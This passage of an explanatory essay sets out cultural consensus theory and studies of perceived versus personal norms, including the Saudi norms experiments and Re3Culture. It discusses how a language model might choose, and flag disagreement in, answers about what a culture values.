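A teacher who had lost the answer key to an exam could work out most of the answers from the students' papers. Students who had studied would tend to agree with each other because most of their answers would be right, while the rest would make scattered mistakes. The teacher could identify the good students by looking at who agrees with whom, and then give their answers more weight.

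Romney and colleagues built cultural consensus theory on this reasoning. An anthropologist asks people a set of questions without knowing the answers or who is well informed. The theory's statistical model uses the agreement among their responses to estimate both the shared answer key and each person's *cultural competence*, the probability that the person knows the answer to a question. If this works, a culture can have a single set of correct answers even though its members disagree, and that set could be the target for a language model.

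The statistical model makes three assumptions:

- **One common truth.** Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
- **Independent answers.** People agree only because each of them knows part of the same key. They don't copy each other or share mistakes.
- **Equal difficulty.** Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

In its basic form, it also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, with no tendency to say yes.

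### Estimating competence without the answers

Let D be a person's competence and L the number of options. The person knows the answer with probability D. Otherwise he or she guesses, and one guess in L is right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

D + (1 − D)/L.

Someone with a competence of 0.7 who faces five options will be right 76% of the time, 70% from knowledge and 6% from luck.

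If we had the answers, we could mark each person's test and solve this formula for D. Without them, we can still count how often two people give the same answer. If both know the answer, which happens with probability D₁D₂, they are certain to match. If at least one of them guesses, they match with probability 1/L. The probability of a match is therefore

D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

Solving this for the product of the two competences gives

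D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1),

where M is the share of questions on which the two people matched. This is the correction for guessing. For yes-or-no questions it simplifies to 2M − 1, so two people who match half the time get a product of zero, because two people flipping coins would match as often.

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three people form three pairs, which is. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer 200 yes-or-no questions:

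| Pair | Share of questions on which they match | Product of their competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 68% | 0.36 |
| Ana and Cleo | 63.5% | 0.27 |
| Ben and Cleo | 56% | 0.12 |

If we multiply the two products that include Ana's competence and divide by the third, Ben's and Cleo's competences cancel, leaving the square of Ana's. This gives 0.36 × 0.27 / 0.12 = 0.81, so Ana's competence is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, and Cleo's is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. We now know that Ana is by far the best informed of the three, without knowing any of the correct answers.

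With more people, there are more equations than unknowns, and because of chance, no set of competences satisfies every equation exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore look for the set that comes closest.

### From competence to a key

Suppose that on one of the questions Ana says yes while Ben and Cleo say no. With two options, the formula for a correct answer gives Ana a 95% chance of being right, Ben 70% and Cleo 65%. We can compare how probable their three answers would be under each possible truth:

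- If the correct answer is yes, Ana is right and the others are wrong. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.100.
- If the correct answer is no, Ana is wrong and the others are right. The probability is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.023.

If yes and no seemed equally likely before anyone answered, Bayes' theorem gives yes a probability of 0.100/(0.100 + 0.023), or 0.81. The estimated key is therefore yes, although most of the three people answered no.

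For yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a vote in which each person's weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D). Ana's weight is 2.94, Ben's is 0.85 and Cleo's is 0.62, so Ana outvotes the other two together. The consensus key can differ from the majority's answer only when some people are more competent than others, because equally competent people's votes count equally.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on a general knowledge test, where they could check the results. They asked 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false questions. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the real answers, and the estimated key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. A key estimated from only four of the students, two strong and two weak, was still right on 37. All three errors were on questions that split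 these students two against two.

The question that the full group got wrong was whether an actor called Burton played Spartacus in the film. Most of the students thought he did, but Kirk Douglas played the role. The method assumes that wrong answers are random guesses, so it treats a mistake that many people share as knowledge. Romney and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out such errors completely.

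### Testing whether there is one key

Romney and colleagues can calculate competences and a key from many sets of answers, including some from people who share no key, so they need a test of their assumptions.

Three people cannot provide one, because their three equations leave nothing over to check. A fourth person can. Suppose Dev has a competence of 0.5. His products with Ana, Ben and Cleo should then be 0.45, 0.20 and 0.15. We can divide the four people into two pairs in three different ways and multiply the two pairs' products each time:

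- Ana and Ben, Cleo and Dev: 0.36 × 0.15 = 0.054
- Ana and Cleo, Ben and Dev: 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054
- Ana and Dev, Ben and Cleo: 0.45 × 0.12 = 0.054.

The results are equal because each comes from multiplying the same four competences. They would differ if Ana and Ben followed one key and Cleo and Dev followed an unrelated one, because the products within each pair would be well above zero and all the others close to zero.

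Factor analysis makes this comparison for everyone at once. It looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that can reproduce the whole table of products. If a single key explains people's agreement, one factor should be large, with a positive value for everyone, and the rest should be small. Each person's value on the large factor then estimates their competence. Aunger reports the usual rule of thumb that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second.

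Susan Weller, one of the theory's three originators, had asked people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 to sort 27 diseases in two ways. They divided them into contagious and not contagious, and into those that need a "hot" remedy and those that need a "cold" one. The test gave opposite results for the two:

| | Contagion | Hot or cold remedies |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 24 | 23 |
| Share of variance, first factor | 0.69 | 0.23 |
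| Share of variance, second factor | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| People with a negative value on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two people's answers | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Contagion passed easily, with an average competence of 0.82, but hot and cold remedies failed. Romney and colleagues wondered whether the townspeople followed two different keys for remedies, so they analysed the 12 people with positive values separately. That group failed too, with first and second factors of 0.24 and 0.22. The researchers concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need which remedy.

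A key that passes the test still only records what a group believes is correct. In the Guatemalan data, 17 of the 24 people classified polio as not contagious. A doctor would call this the same kind of mistake as the one about Spartacus, but it is the answer an anthropologist studying the townspeople's beliefs is looking for. A language model should report this belief when asked what local people think about polio, but should not rely on it when asked whether to keep a sick child at home.

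The test also applies to a set of questions as a whole, not to each question. In the contagion data, 14 people said that tonsillitis is contagious and 10 said that it is not, a 58–42 split close to the one on Q2 of the four example questions. Yet the method classified tonsillitis, like every other disease, with more than 99.99% confidence.

That confidence looks misplaced. If all 24 people had the average competence of 0.82, ten or more of them would answer wrongly about a given disease only about once in 48,000 times. It seems more likely that tonsillitis was a harder question than the others, or that people had different illnesses in mind. Romney and colleagues warn against relying too much on the answer to any single question. They found in simulations that differences in difficulty do little harm to the overall results, but a contested question can still go unnoticed in a set on which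 people mostly agree.

### How many people a key requires

One attraction of the theory is that it justifies small samples. Romney and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher has to ask if the questions are true-or-false and the assumptions hold:

| Average competence | To classify 95% of questions with 99% confidence | To classify 99% of questions with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
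| 0.5 | 23 people | well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 14 people | 23 people |
| 0.7 | 9 people | 16 people |

These numbers are much smaller than the 1,200 people in a typical national sample of the World Values Survey because the two methods estimate different things. A survey estimates the percentage of people who give each answer, which takes many respondents to do precisely. Consensus analysis is only used to identify the correct answer, and nine reasonably knowledgeable people who share a key are usually enough for that.

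The calculation gives some support to cultural benchmarks that rely on five people per question. With an average competence of 0.7, five people are enough to classify 80% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. This holds only if the five share an answer key, which no one can check from a benchmark that keeps only the majority's answer.

### Does the theory suit values?

Romney and colleagues require the questions to be part of a shared belief system and not "idiosyncratic preferences", which they thought would need other models. In practice they were less strict, citing a study by Weller, Romney and D. P. Orr that compared people's views on disciplining children with their group's values and used the comparison to predict which families would hit their children.

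They defended the exclusion by arguing that if everyone had an idiosyncratic view, people could not agree on what words mean, and a coherent culture could not exist. This repeats the argument from communication, which shows only that people need a common vocabulary.

The theory gives an odd account of disagreement about personal values. On Q2, 550 of 1,000 adults say yes and 450 say no. The formula predicts this split if the correct answer is yes and everyone has a competence of 0.1. On this interpretation, 100 people know that the answer is yes and the other 900 guess, half yes and half no. The theory therefore treats all 450 people who say no as guessing, even if they have held that view all their lives.

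A retest can show whether dissenters are guessing. James Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens, asked them to name the kinds of manioc growing there, and later retested them. Those who agreed most with the group on the first test were also the most consistent between tests. People who gave unusual names tended to change them, so their disagreement was probably error. A woman with a firm minority view on inheritance, however, would presumably give the same answer both times.

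**High confidence does not require wide agreement.** If everyone has a competence of 0.1, each vote on Q2 has a weight of about 0.2. Yes leads by 100 votes, so the odds that yes is correct are more than 500 million to one. If we had asked only 100 people and 55 had said yes, the lead would have been ten votes and the probability that yes is correct about 88%. Agreement is 55% in both cases, but the larger group gives higher confidence because confidence depends on the number of votes separating the two answers.

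So a researcher who reports with near-certainty that the culture's answer to Q2 is yes has done the arithmetic correctly. But the calculation assumes that a correct answer exists and only works out which one it is. If the question has no correct answer, the probability is meaningless, so the researcher has to test the fit before looking at the answer key.

A whole questionnaire of questions like Q2 would fail that test. For true-or-false questions, the average correlation between two people's answers is roughly the square of their average competence, or about 0.01 here. Romney and colleagues say their assumptions probably do not hold if the correlation is much below 0.3. But if a researcher mixed Q2 in with 19 questions like Q1, on which 92% agree, the set as a whole would pass. The researcher would then estimate people's competence at about 0.8, mostly from those 19 questions, and be even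 more confident about the answer to Q2 than before.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a correct answer exists. Aunger cites Roy D'Andrade's observation about word association tests, in which people say the first word that comes to mind and no answer is right or wrong. People who give the common responses still tend to have the other marks of expertise, such as higher intelligence. People may therefore agree the way experts do on questions where nobody can be an expert.

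The theory is easier to defend when the question is about the community rather than the person answering. For example, "Would people here criticise a father who left everything to his sons?" has a correct answer, and some people know it better than others.

### Aunger's test in the Ituri Forest

Aunger tested whether the method produces the same key each time it should. He used interviews about food avoidance with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He varied the data in ways he thought could easily happen in fieldwork, such as removing the youngest people, selecting particular sets of questions, or coding the answers differently, and ran the standard analysis each time.

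The results varied a good deal:

- The key differed significantly from one analysis to the next. When he drew random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group, their keys differed almost as much as the keys of different ethnic groups did.
- It was fairly easy to put together a sample that failed the test of fit, although all his other analyses indicated that the food avoidances were consensual.
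- People's competence scores depended on whom he grouped them with.
- Those with high scores were not the people one would expect to be experts. They did not have more schooling or higher intelligence, hold recognised roles as keepers of tradition, or occupy central positions in social networks.

Aunger reports in his footnotes that this part of his work was a major point of contention with his referees. He admits that he broke some unwritten rules of the method by constructing samples, coding some answers as missing and coding the same data in several ways. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply to part of his case that changing what counts as an avoidance changes the question, so we should expect a different answer key.

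This is a weak reply to the result for random samples from one ethnic group, because Aunger changed only who was included. Romney and colleagues calculated that a small sample may leave some questions undecided but should classify fewer than 1% of them wrongly. If random samples of the same people give conflicting answers with high confidence, one of the assumptions must be false. How serious this is depends on how different the ethnic groups are. They live in the same forest, and if they avoid mostly the same foods, "almost as much as between ethnic groups" could be a small amount.

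Aunger accepts that a person's competence ought to depend on the comparison group, since a person can know one group's customs better than another's. But he is concerned that the method does not identify the right group, and the ethnic groups in his data did not always show the highest consensus. Anyone who wants an answer key for a whole country faces the same choice. A researcher who pools all Kenyans assumes that they share one key, and only the test of fit guards against a wrong assumption.

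### Models with several keys

Later versions of the theory use the data to help identify the groups. Royce Anders and William Batchelder published a version in 2012 that allows different people to follow different answer keys on yes-or-no questions, and another for ordered scales in 2013. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) extended the approach to answers on a continuous scale, such as a probability between 0 and 1.

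In these models each person follows one key, but the researcher does not know in advance who follows which. Anders and colleagues prove that the correlation between two people's answers is then the product of three numbers: how closely the first person's answers follow their own key, how closely the second person's answers follow theirs, and how similar the two keys are. If both people have the same key, the last number is 1 and the formula reduces to the one-key theory. If their keys are unrelated, the last number is 0, so even two experts' answers will be uncorrelated. As a result, the number of large factors tends to match the number of keys.

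This can be applied to Q3, to which 90% of northerners and 20% of southerners say yes. One question cannot reveal a second key, so suppose there are 20 questions. On some of them the districts give opposite answers, as on Q3. On the rest they give the same answer, with 90% of northerners and 80% of southerners choosing it. If the north has its own key, a northerner's competence is 0.8, because 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. A southerner's competence on the southern key is 0.6. Leaving sampling error aside, the one-key test then gives these results:

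| Questions out of 20 that split like Q3 | Size of first factor compared with second | Values on the first factor | One-key test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | there is no second factor | all positive | passes |
| 5 | 3.5 times as large | all positive | passes |
| 10 | 1.8 times as large | southerners at zero | fails |
| 20 | there is no second factor | southerners negative | fails |

The last row shows why the competence values have to be positive. If the districts disagree about everything, a northerner and a southerner match on only 26% of the questions, far less often than if both answered by flipping coins. A single factor can describe this pattern well, but only if southerners have negative competence, as though they knew the answers and gave the opposite ones.

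The row with five split questions is more troubling, because the districts have opposite answers to a quarter of the questionnaire and still pass. The analysis would then produce a single key that gives yes as the answer to Q3 with near certainty, although 80% of southerners say no. It would also estimate northerners' competence at 0.76 and southerners' at 0.44, although southerners' competence is 0.6 by the southern key. Southerners would seem to know less about their culture because the analysis has marked them against the northern answers.

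With two keys, the answer to Q3 is yes in the north and no in the south, and the theory assigns people in both districts the right competence. This would be a reason for a language model to check which district a user is asking about before answering. But a second key doesn't help with Q2, where each district is split 55 to 45, unless the people who agree on Q2 also agree with each other on other questions. If they do, perhaps because Q2 divides the old from the young, each age group could have its own key. Otherwise, every version of the theory will treat the people who say no to Q2 as guessing.

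Anders and colleagues acknowledge that a second key may not show up as a large factor if it resembles the first or if few people hold it. They recommend fitting models with one key, two keys and so on, then generating artificial answers from each model. The researcher chooses the smallest number of keys whose artificial answers have the same pattern of factors as the real ones. This should sometimes catch a second key that the three-to-one rule misses. When they tried the method on simulated answers from 60 people with three keys and 30 questions, it assigned everyone to the right key. It could identify groups as small as six people with 30 questions, or 25 people with nine questions.

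Those tests used data that came from a few distinct keys. The number of keys is harder to interpret with real people. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) develops a version that estimates the number of keys as part of the analysis, and applies it to 40 sets of ratings. People had rated how funny jokes were, how healthy foods were, how risky technologies were, how effective leaders were, and how trustworthy, attractive or happy faces looked in pictures.

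A single answer key was not the best fit for any of the 40 datasets, and the best fit used 4.8 keys on average. In 23 of the datasets, at least half the raters shared one key. Raters agreed strongly on the healthiness of food and the hair colour of faces, and less strongly on whether a face looked liberal or happy. The best fit used seven keys for judgments of leadership and 12 for judgments of jokes.

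This is evidence that a single key is often too simple for judgments of this kind, but there are reasons not to take the numbers of keys literally. The method may add keys too readily, since it seems unlikely that people belong to different cultures in how they judge hair colour. The gain in accuracy was also modest. For items the method had not seen, several keys explained an average of 41% of the variation in ratings, compared with 33% for one key. For jokes, 12 keys did no better than one. People who rate faces similarly also need not be a community whose members have learned from each other.

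Gürkan and Suchow also addressed a limitation that matters more for language models. The original theory works like a lookup table, so it has almost no ability to estimate the answer to a question nobody was asked. Their version represents each joke, food or face by a list of numbers from a neural network, and learns how those numbers relate to the answers in each key. It can then predict a group's answer about a food that wasn't on the questionnaire.

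### Which view of culture the theory supports

The assumption of one common truth comes from the shared view, in which a culture's content is the same for all its members. But Romney and colleagues also took much from the distributed view. They cited John Roberts's argument that no single brain can hold a whole culture, and D'Andrade's that societies divide up the work of knowing things. They pointed out that a person who knows a lot about sailing may not know much about tennis, so the best informants can differ by subject. Boster similarly found that Aguaruna women knew more about manioc than men did.

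However, the original theory allows people to differ only in how much of the key they know. Boster also found that women from the same family or household gave more similar answers than unrelated women. Some of them had presumably learned the names from each other, along with any local peculiarities. Theodore Schwartz would have counted this pattern as part of the culture, but it violates the original theory's assumption that people answer independently.

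If the theory allows several keys, it can describe who disagrees with whom, which brings it closer to the distributed view. But it still assigns each person one key and treats any departure from that key as error. A woman who follows northern custom on inheritance and southern custom on marriage would look like an incompetent member of whichever district the analysis put her in. A country where people move or marry between regions may have many such people.

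## Should the target be what people value or what they think others expect?

"What do you value?" and "What do people here value?" are different questions. Each has its own modal answer and response distribution, and may have its own consensus key. On Q4 of the four example questions, the modal answers are opposites:

| | "Do you say yes?" | "Do most people here say yes?" |
|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | yes | no |
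| Response distribution | 55% yes, 45% no | 20% yes, 80% no |
| Competence that would produce this split | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The last row comes from the formula in cultural consensus theory, assuming that everyone is equally competent and that the modal answer is correct. A competence of 0.1, as on Q2, would mean that nearly everyone is guessing. But 0.6 is respectable, and a whole questionnaire with such splits would probably pass the test for a single answer key. The answer in that key would be that most people here say no.

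That belief is false, because 55% say yes, but the theory cannot be used to detect a mistake that so many people share. The key records what people believe the norm is, and people act on such beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong.

### Culture as perceived consensus

Some psychologists think that culture works largely through these beliefs about other people. Chi-yue Chiu (not the Chiu of CulturalBench), Gelfand and colleagues set out three premises in *Intersubjective Culture* (2010). People form a picture of what is widely believed around them, which can differ from what they believe themselves. They sometimes act on that picture rather than on their own values. This sustains the picture, because others see them conform and conclude that they agree.

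The review collects several examples of the gap between what people value and what they think others value. In one survey, most Japanese respondents expected other Japanese to value interdependence more than independence, but most wanted to be independent themselves. South Koreans rated themselves as less collectivist than other South Koreans, and Americans rated themselves as less individualist than other Americans.

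In *Culture as Common Sense*, Zou, Tam and Morris (2009) tested whether perceived norms also predict what people do. They reanalysed data from 235 students in Arizona and 270 in Silesia, Poland, who had answered 13 pairs of questions. In each pair, students rated how often people in their country do something, such as consult their family before an important decision, and how good or bad they themselves considered it. On a seven-point scale, Poles described their country as more collectivist than Americans described theirs (3.56 against 3.16), but the two groups did not differ significantly in personal collectivism (3.81 and 3.90).

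The students also imagined that a soft drink company had asked them to take part in a survey. Some rated how likely they would be to agree if all their fellow students had agreed, and if none had. Others rated how likely they would be to agree if they had always agreed to such requests before, and if they never had. Students who saw their country as more collectivist gave more weight to their peers' choices and less to their own past choices. The correlations for peers' choices were 0.24 in the United States and 0.32 in Poland. No correlation with the students' personal collectivism was larger than 0.10.

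These correlations are modest and the request was hypothetical. The questions about the country were also about how often people do things, which is not quite the same as what they value. Zou and colleagues conclude only that perceived consensus explained cultural differences as much as personal views did across their four studies. Their last study is better evidence of cause and effect. They reminded people who belonged to two cultures of one of them, and the participants' judgments followed what they thought members of that culture believed.

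Perceived norms seem to predict some behaviour better, and personal values the rest. Chiu and colleagues cite research by Ronald Fischer in which perceived norms predicted conforming and traditional behaviour, while personal values predicted helping others and acting independently. In another study they cite, Japanese participants stopped preferring to go along with the majority once it was clear that their choice would have no social consequences. Perceived norms are therefore a better guide to what people wear to a funeral than to whether they give money anonymously.

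This research also provides a separate measure of the pressure on individuals, which Shalom Schwartz's defence of national culture lacked. Chiu and colleagues report that countries differ more, and more consistently, in perceived norms than in personal values, and that a country's perceived norms usually match the values built into its institutions. D'Andrade's institutionalised values would produce the same pattern. But people can be badly wrong about what their neighbours think.

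### What Saudi men thought other men thought

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh in October 2017. Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They stated anonymously whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. The closest guess won $20.

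87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. So the typical man knew that most agreed but underestimated how many. A model that gave only the most common answer to each question would answer yes to both, which would not show the misperception.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could take a $5 gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again:

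| | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for employment. The later results rely on the husbands' own reports, and the researchers lost about a quarter of the men between the two stages. Some of the increase in applications may have come from the job service rather than a lasting change in beliefs.

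In a second experiment, which had a firmer outcome, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home for 200 riyals or interviewing them in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport. It told half of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. In that half, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the other women. According to the company's records, 27% turned up there, compared with 15% of the others.

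In the national survey of about 1,500 men, Bursztyn and colleagues used a *list experiment* to check whether the men had simply given the researchers a polite answer. Some men saw three statements about the labour market, and others saw the same three plus the one about women working. Each man reported only how many he agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that 80% supported women working, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

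The misperception may persist because men seldom discuss the subject. In a later survey of 703 married men, 59% said it rarely or very rarely came up among their male friends and relatives. Those who discussed it very often underestimated support by about 4 percentage points, and those who discussed it very rarely by about 40. But men may instead avoid the subject because they expect disapproval.

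The statement was also weak. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his wife stay at home, and most of the men chose the gift card even after seeing the true figure. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University the same question and again found that they underestimated support. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Evidence that people misperceive the norm on one question is therefore a poor reason to assume that they misperceive it on another, even when the topic is nearly the same.

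Zou and colleagues think that when people misjudge a norm, they usually assume others are more traditional than they are. In the 1960s, for example, white Americans overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation, and those who knew only white people overestimated most. The proposed explanation is that people talking to members of their own group frame what they say in terms of a tradition everyone knows, so they seem more traditional than they are. If this is right, the text that language models learn from could have the same bias, since people write most of it for others to read.

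### Asking the same people both questions

Yao and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer in a dataset called Re3Culture. They recruited more than 700 people, over 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in questionnaires based on Schwartz's and Hofstede's frameworks and wrote principles of behaviour for topics such as obligations to parents. They also answered more than 6,000 questions about realistic situations and ranked the values behind each answer.

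They did this from two perspectives. For the *perceived-community* perspective, they had to report what their community broadly recognises or expects today, even if they disagreed with it. For the *personal* perspective, they had to report what they themselves considered important, without substituting the mainstream position.

The same people gave both sets of answers, which were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Perceived norms may favour the most visible customs, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. Personal answers are direct evidence of what members value, but they mix shared values with individual tastes. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the perspective that suits the purpose, and point out that existing datasets usually don't make clear which one people were reporting.

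Average scores on Schwartz's ten values, based on personal answers on a six-point scale, differed on average by 0.306 between demographic groups within a country (defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity) and by 0.354 between countries. This seems to support the distributed view, but averages for small groups are noisy, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. All four countries are in Asia, and a wider selection would probably differ more.

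**Simulated people resemble the perceived norm.** The researchers had language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro, answer as members of each culture. In nearly all the cultures, the simulated answers were closer to the participants' perceived norms than to their personal values. In one prompt, the researchers encouraged this by asking for values "widely shared" in the culture. In another, they described a respondent's demographic profile and asked for that person's own view, but Yao and colleagues found that such details did not make the simulations represent people evenly. The simulated answers were also closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older adults, and they varied less between demographic profiles than real people's answers varied between groups.

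This matters to anyone who uses a model in place of a survey. When asked to play a citizen, a model with the same tendency would answer no to Q4, although most citizens privately say yes.

**Questionnaires are a poor guide to what people value in particular situations.** Yao and colleagues compared each participant's order of the ten values from the Schwartz questionnaire with the values the same person had ranked for a concrete question. When a participant ranked one value above another for that question, such as security above tradition, the questionnaire gave the same order about 53% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model had to translate the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten categories, and any errors would pull the result towards chance.

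Participants' priorities changed with the topic. On questions of law and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as average shares of the total weight). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction more than three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A country's high ranking of conformity is therefore little help to a model in predicting what people there think a daughter should study.

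People's answers alone do not reveal their values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about social order. Ratings of models' replies are even weaker evidence of values. In one set of conversations about values and controversial topics, 11.4% of users' explanations for preferring a reply mentioned agreement with its values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

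### Which requests need which answer

Someone who asks what people in Riyadh think about married women working is asking about personal values. A good answer would say that about four in five young married men in a 2018 national survey thought it should be allowed. The perceived norm would be the wrong answer to this question, no matter how many people believe it.

Suppose a woman asks instead how her husband's friends will react if she takes a job. The model then needs the perceived norm, because what the friends say depends partly on what each thinks the others approve of. But an answer based only on the perceived norm would probably lead her to expect too much hostility, since most of the friends may not object. It would help her most to hear both that most young married men supported women working and that most of them underestimated how many others did. She also knows things that surveys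 don't measure, such as whether her husband's closest friend is one of the men who object.

The distinction makes little difference for much etiquette. If 92% of hosts want guests to take off their shoes and everybody knows it, as may be true of Q1, both questions have the same answer.

When a model imitates people, the right target depends on what those people are supposed to be doing. A simulated respondent to the World Values Survey should mostly give personal values, because most of the survey's questions ask for them. A simulated wedding guest should mostly follow perceived norms. Asking a model to answer "as a typical Kenyan" doesn't specify which target to use, so a model that gives the perceived norm may score lower on a survey-based test even if it describes that norm correctly.

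### Could a model keep a mistaken norm alive?

If people in the country of Q4 read in a model's answer that their neighbours say no, more of those who privately say yes may hide their view. Their silence would then make the claim look true to the next person who asks. Most people hear about a norm from a few acquaintances, but millions could get the same mistaken account from one model.

Studies support parts of this process. Chiu and colleagues cite a study at Princeton in which male students overestimated how comfortable others were with heavy drinking, and their own attitudes gradually moved towards the norm they imagined. The Saudi experiments show that one piece of information about a norm can change behaviour, and Re3Culture shows that simulated people lean towards perceived norms.

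None of these studies shows that a language model has sustained a mistaken norm. The Saudi participants received true information from researchers or an employer, and it mostly corrected their beliefs upwards. The closest test of a downward correction is the group of men who had not underestimated support, most of whom learned that it was lower than they had thought. Their sign-up rate was 31% without the information and 28% with it, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of 126. Discouraging news may have less effect than encouraging news, or the group may have been too small to reveal an effect.

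Researchers could test this directly by having people ask a model about a norm that their community misperceives. Some would get the perceived norm and others the survey figures, and researchers would compare the two groups' beliefs and behavior some months later. The experiment could also show whether a model can correct a misperception, which seems at least as likely as sustaining one. People can ask a model in private about subjects they avoid with their friends, and the survey company's message to the women it recruited was only a few sentences long.

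## When should a model say that a culture is divided?

Besides choosing an answer or reproducing the spread of answers, a model can add a *flag*, a sentence telling the user that members of the culture disagree about the question.

If a model doesn't mention a disagreement that the user needed to know about, it presents one side's answer as the whole culture's. If it says a culture is divided on a question that nearly everyone there answers alike, it wastes the user's time and can make a safe custom look risky.

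How much disagreement justifies a flag depends on how much harm these errors do. Suppose the effort of reading the flag counts as one unit of harm to the user, and following the majority's answer in front of someone who rejects it counts as *h* units. If the flag prevents the second harm, it is worth adding when the share of dissenters multiplied by *h* is more than 1. This means *h* has to be above 12.5 on Q1 of the four example questions, where 8% dissent, but only above about 2.2 on Q2, where 45% dissent. A model should flag a question about taking photographs at a funeral at a lower level of dissent than one about greeting a shopkeeper, because a mistake at a funeral does more harm.

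### Signals of a contested question

Survey data offer several signs that a question is contested, and they pick out different questions:

| | Majority share | Share of variance between districts | What people expect others to say | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 92% | 0% | not measured | none |
| Q2 | 55% | 0% | not measured | people disagree within both districts |
| Q3 | 55% | 49% | not measured | the districts disagree |
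| Q4 | 55% | 0% | 80% expect most others to say no | private views differ from expectations |

**A low majority share** is the obvious sign of division, and it separates Q1 from the other three. But the share also depends on how many answers the survey offers. If 45% of people strongly agree with a statement and 40% agree, the most common answer has less than half the responses, although 85% of people are on the same side. A rule that flagged every share below 60% would flag more than half of the question–country pairs that Wu, Chen and colleagues tested, including some where people differ only in how strongly they hold the same view. Merging answers on the same side of a scale avoids this.

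Sample size matters too. With 1,000 randomly chosen adults, a figure of 55% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. With 100 adults from one region, the margin is about 10 points, so the majority there could be on either side.

**The share of variance between groups** measures how much of the disagreement is between groups, but not whether people disagree. It is zero for both Q1 and Q2. Groups can have opposite majorities even when the share is small, so it is also worth checking whether the most common answer differs between groups. Researchers also have to choose which groups to compare, and if they try 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the population, about one will probably look statistically significant at the 5% level by chance.

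The one-factor test from cultural consensus theory is less useful here because it applies to a whole questionnaire. If the questionnaire fails, there is good reason to be careful with the entire topic, but a pass is weak evidence about any one question.

**A gap between personal values and perceived norms** is the only sign that distinguishes Q4 from Q2, and it can appear even when people hardly disagree. The Saudi men in Bursztyn and colleagues' study largely agreed about women working but underestimated how much they agreed. A model describing their views should correct that misperception rather than report a deep division. Nobody has measured perceived norms for Q1, Q2 or Q3, so a similar gap could exist on any of them.

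These signs lead to a different sentence for each question:

- **Q1:** "Yes, about nine in ten adults here say so."
- **Q2:** "People are divided on this in both the north and the south, with about 55% saying yes and 45% no."
- **Q3:** "It depends on the district, because 90% of people in the north say yes and 80% in the south say no."
- **Q4:** "A small majority, about 55%, privately say yes, but most people expect others to say no."

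The sentence for Q1 has no flag, but readers can still tell from "nine in ten" that a minority exists. The sentence for Q3 also works for a user who hasn't said where they live.

### Overton pluralism and its benchmarks

Overton pluralism is the closest property to flagging that researchers have measured. It is named after the *Overton window*, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A response is fully Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They do not give a percentage, so it is unclear whether the 8% who say no to Q1 are a significant swath.

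Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a score. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, a response's coverage is

(number of viewpoints in W(x) that the response represents) / (number of viewpoints in W(x)).

A response covers a viewpoint if most people who hold that viewpoint feel that the response represents it. A model's *OvertonScore* is the average share of viewpoints that its responses cover, taken over many questions. Another version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

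The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, for example. A response that represents only the 61% of participants who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of 0.66.

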